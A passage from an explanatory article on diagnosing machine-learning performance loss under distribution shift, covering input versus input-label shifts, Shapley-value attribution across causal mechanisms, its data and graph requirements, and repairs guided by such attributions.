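| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
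| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is a check, because the researchers created that shift by changing only the mix of ages. Input-label shifts caused over half the loss in 87.2% of the 169 pairs of places or times with a loss of more than 8 points (80% in the study's introduction). These figures describe large losses, not shifts in general. In five popular tests that compare groups by sex and race, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group.

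They suspect that the relationship between inputs and labels often shifts in tables because tables leave out relevant facts, such as local economic conditions. A photograph usually contains most of the information needed to label it, so shifts in the inputs themselves matter more for images. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also describes input shifts as dominant in vision and language. This suggests that the developer's model will have trouble recognising cyclists mostly when the scenes are unfamiliar. Predicting what they will do depends more on local habits, which a photograph may not show.

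### Dividing a change among causal mechanisms

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, divide a change more finely than into two parts. They start from a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For the census data, they assumed that education affects occupation and that both affect income. The distribution then splits into three factors:

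$$P(\text{education})\cdot P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{education})\cdot P(\text{income}\mid\text{education},\text{occupation}).$$

Each factor is a *mechanism*, a rule for how one variable depends on its direct causes. To explain why men earn more than women, one can replace the women's mechanisms, one at a time, with the men's and record how average income changes. The effect of each replacement depends on which mechanisms one has already replaced, so a single order would give arbitrary results. Budhathoki and colleagues average each mechanism's effect over all orders. This average is the mechanism's *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

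The researchers found that nearly all of the income gap came from the second mechanism, meaning that men and women with the same education worked in different occupations. Differences in education itself, and in income at the same education and occupation, contributed almost nothing. But the graph leaves out age, which also affects income and differs between the men and women in this dataset. Any effect of age therefore had to appear under one of the three mechanisms in the graph.

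### Dividing a loss of accuracy

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the same approach to divide a model's loss of performance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on the old data. Its accuracy would be 80% if only mechanism A changed and 85% if only B changed. With both changes, it is 70%.

| Order of changes | Loss from A | Loss from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 90 − 80 = 10 | 80 − 70 = 10 |
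| B, then A | 85 − 70 = 15 | 90 − 85 = 5 |
| Average | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The two averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the full loss of 20 points. The separate effects, 10 and 5, add up to only 15, because each change does more damage once the other has happened. For the same reason, a Shapley value doesn't predict the gain from a repair. Reversing A alone would raise accuracy from 70% to 85%, a gain of 15 points, although A's Shapley value is 12.5.

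Nobody has a dataset in which only A changed, so Zhang and colleagues reweight the old records to estimate how the model would perform on one. If older patients make up 10% of the old data and 30% of the new, each older patient in the old data gets a weight of three. For more complicated mechanisms, they get the weights from classifiers trained to tell old records from new ones.

A simple formula shows how this differs from measuring the shift itself. Suppose the label is $\theta X$ plus noise, and the model predicts $\phi X$. The mean of the input $X$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, and $\theta$ changes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. For squared error, the part of the loss due to the input shift is

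$$\tfrac12(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)\big[(\theta_1-\phi)^2+(\theta_2-\phi)^2\big].$$

If the model has learned the right relation and the relation stays the same, then $\phi=\theta_1=\theta_2$ and this part is 0 however far the inputs move, even though a distance between the inputs would keep growing.

The same shift can also harm one model but barely affect another. Zhang and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour usually indicated the label, then changed that relation in the new data. An ordinary network had relied on colour, and the method attributed its entire drop in performance to this mechanism. For a network trained not to depend on colour, the method attributed almost no drop to it. In a test on artificial faces, they changed between one and six mechanisms at random, and the method identified them with an average accuracy of about 90%.

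### Labels, graphs and sample sizes

Attributing a loss requires labels from the new data, because a change in what a raised hand means shows up only in the labels. The reweighting also works only for things that occur in the old data. If a traffic sign exists only in the new city, there is no old photograph of it to give more weight.

Someone also has to supply the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the loss is the same whether $X$ causes $Y$ and the distribution of $X$ changed, or $Y$ causes $X$ and the distribution of $Y$ changed. The correct attribution differs between the two cases, and one generally cannot tell from data alone which variable is the cause. When they deliberately used the wrong graph for a simulated input-label shift, the method attributed the loss to two mechanisms instead of one. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*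 (2026) still describes a correctly assumed graph as the starting point for this kind of analysis.

Small samples also make the estimates inaccurate. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues where the correct contribution of one mechanism was 0.169, the typical error was about 0.18 with 200 records and 0.045 with 50,000. The number of combinations to estimate doubles with each additional mechanism, reaching 1,024 for ten. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer combinations because it changes the mechanisms in a single order, but it ignores how their effects depend on each other. In the worked example, changing A and then B would assign 10 points to each.

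### Repairs guided by an explanation

The right repair depends on the cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* lists three repairs: reweighting existing records, adding a missing variable, and collecting new data from where the model will be used. Reweighting can help with an input shift, but reweighting the old city's photographs would not teach a model that a raised hand now means the opposite.

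Knowing where a relation changed can reduce the amount of new data needed. Liu and colleagues trained one income model for California and one for Puerto Rico, then used a small decision tree to describe the people on whom the models disagreed most. These were mainly college graduates in management, business and education, so a developer could start by collecting labels for them. Choosing a more robust training method in advance is less promising, because *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the study, reports that such methods did no better than ordinary ones.

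Zhang and colleagues used an explanation of a dataset difference to repair a model in a simulated hospital case. They trained the model on patients from the Midwestern United States to predict deaths in intensive care, and tested it on patients from the South. They had made older patients rare in the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. After they added more older patients from the Midwest and retrained the model, its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than adding the 250 available records from the South to the training data. The result is good evidence that an attribution can point to a useful repair, although the researchers had created the age difference themselves.

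They also analysed tissue images from five hospitals, without adding an artificial shift. The method attributed most of the loss in tumour detection to changes in the images rather than in how the images relate to the labels. This fits Kulinski and Inouye's earlier finding that hospitals stain their samples to different strengths, and it suggests that training on images with more varied staining might help.

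Repairing one difference between datasets can also create another. Babbar and colleagues compared answers written by people with answers from a 2022 version of ChatGPT, using a language model to check each answer for five properties. Formal language appeared in 22.6% of the human answers and 93.2% of ChatGPT's, so they had a language model make ChatGPT's answers more casual. The accuracy of a classifier that used the five properties to tell the two sources apart then fell from 85% to 45%. But formal language now appeared in only 10.1% of the rewritten answers, below the human level. Technical references, which had appeared in about 35% of both sets, fell to 18.3% in the rewritten answers. Babbar and colleagues did not retrain the classifier, and a new one might have used these differences to separate the sets again.

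In all of these cases, the people who made the repair had also developed or chosen the method and knew it well. Babbar and colleagues leave how practitioners would benefit most as a question for future work. They note that no standard measure exists for judging explanations of whole datasets, and propose benchmarks with known differences, like the one Truetsch and colleagues later built for driving images. Such a benchmark can measure whether an explanation is correct, but to find out whether it leads to better repairs, researchers would have to give some developers the explanation and others only the distance.
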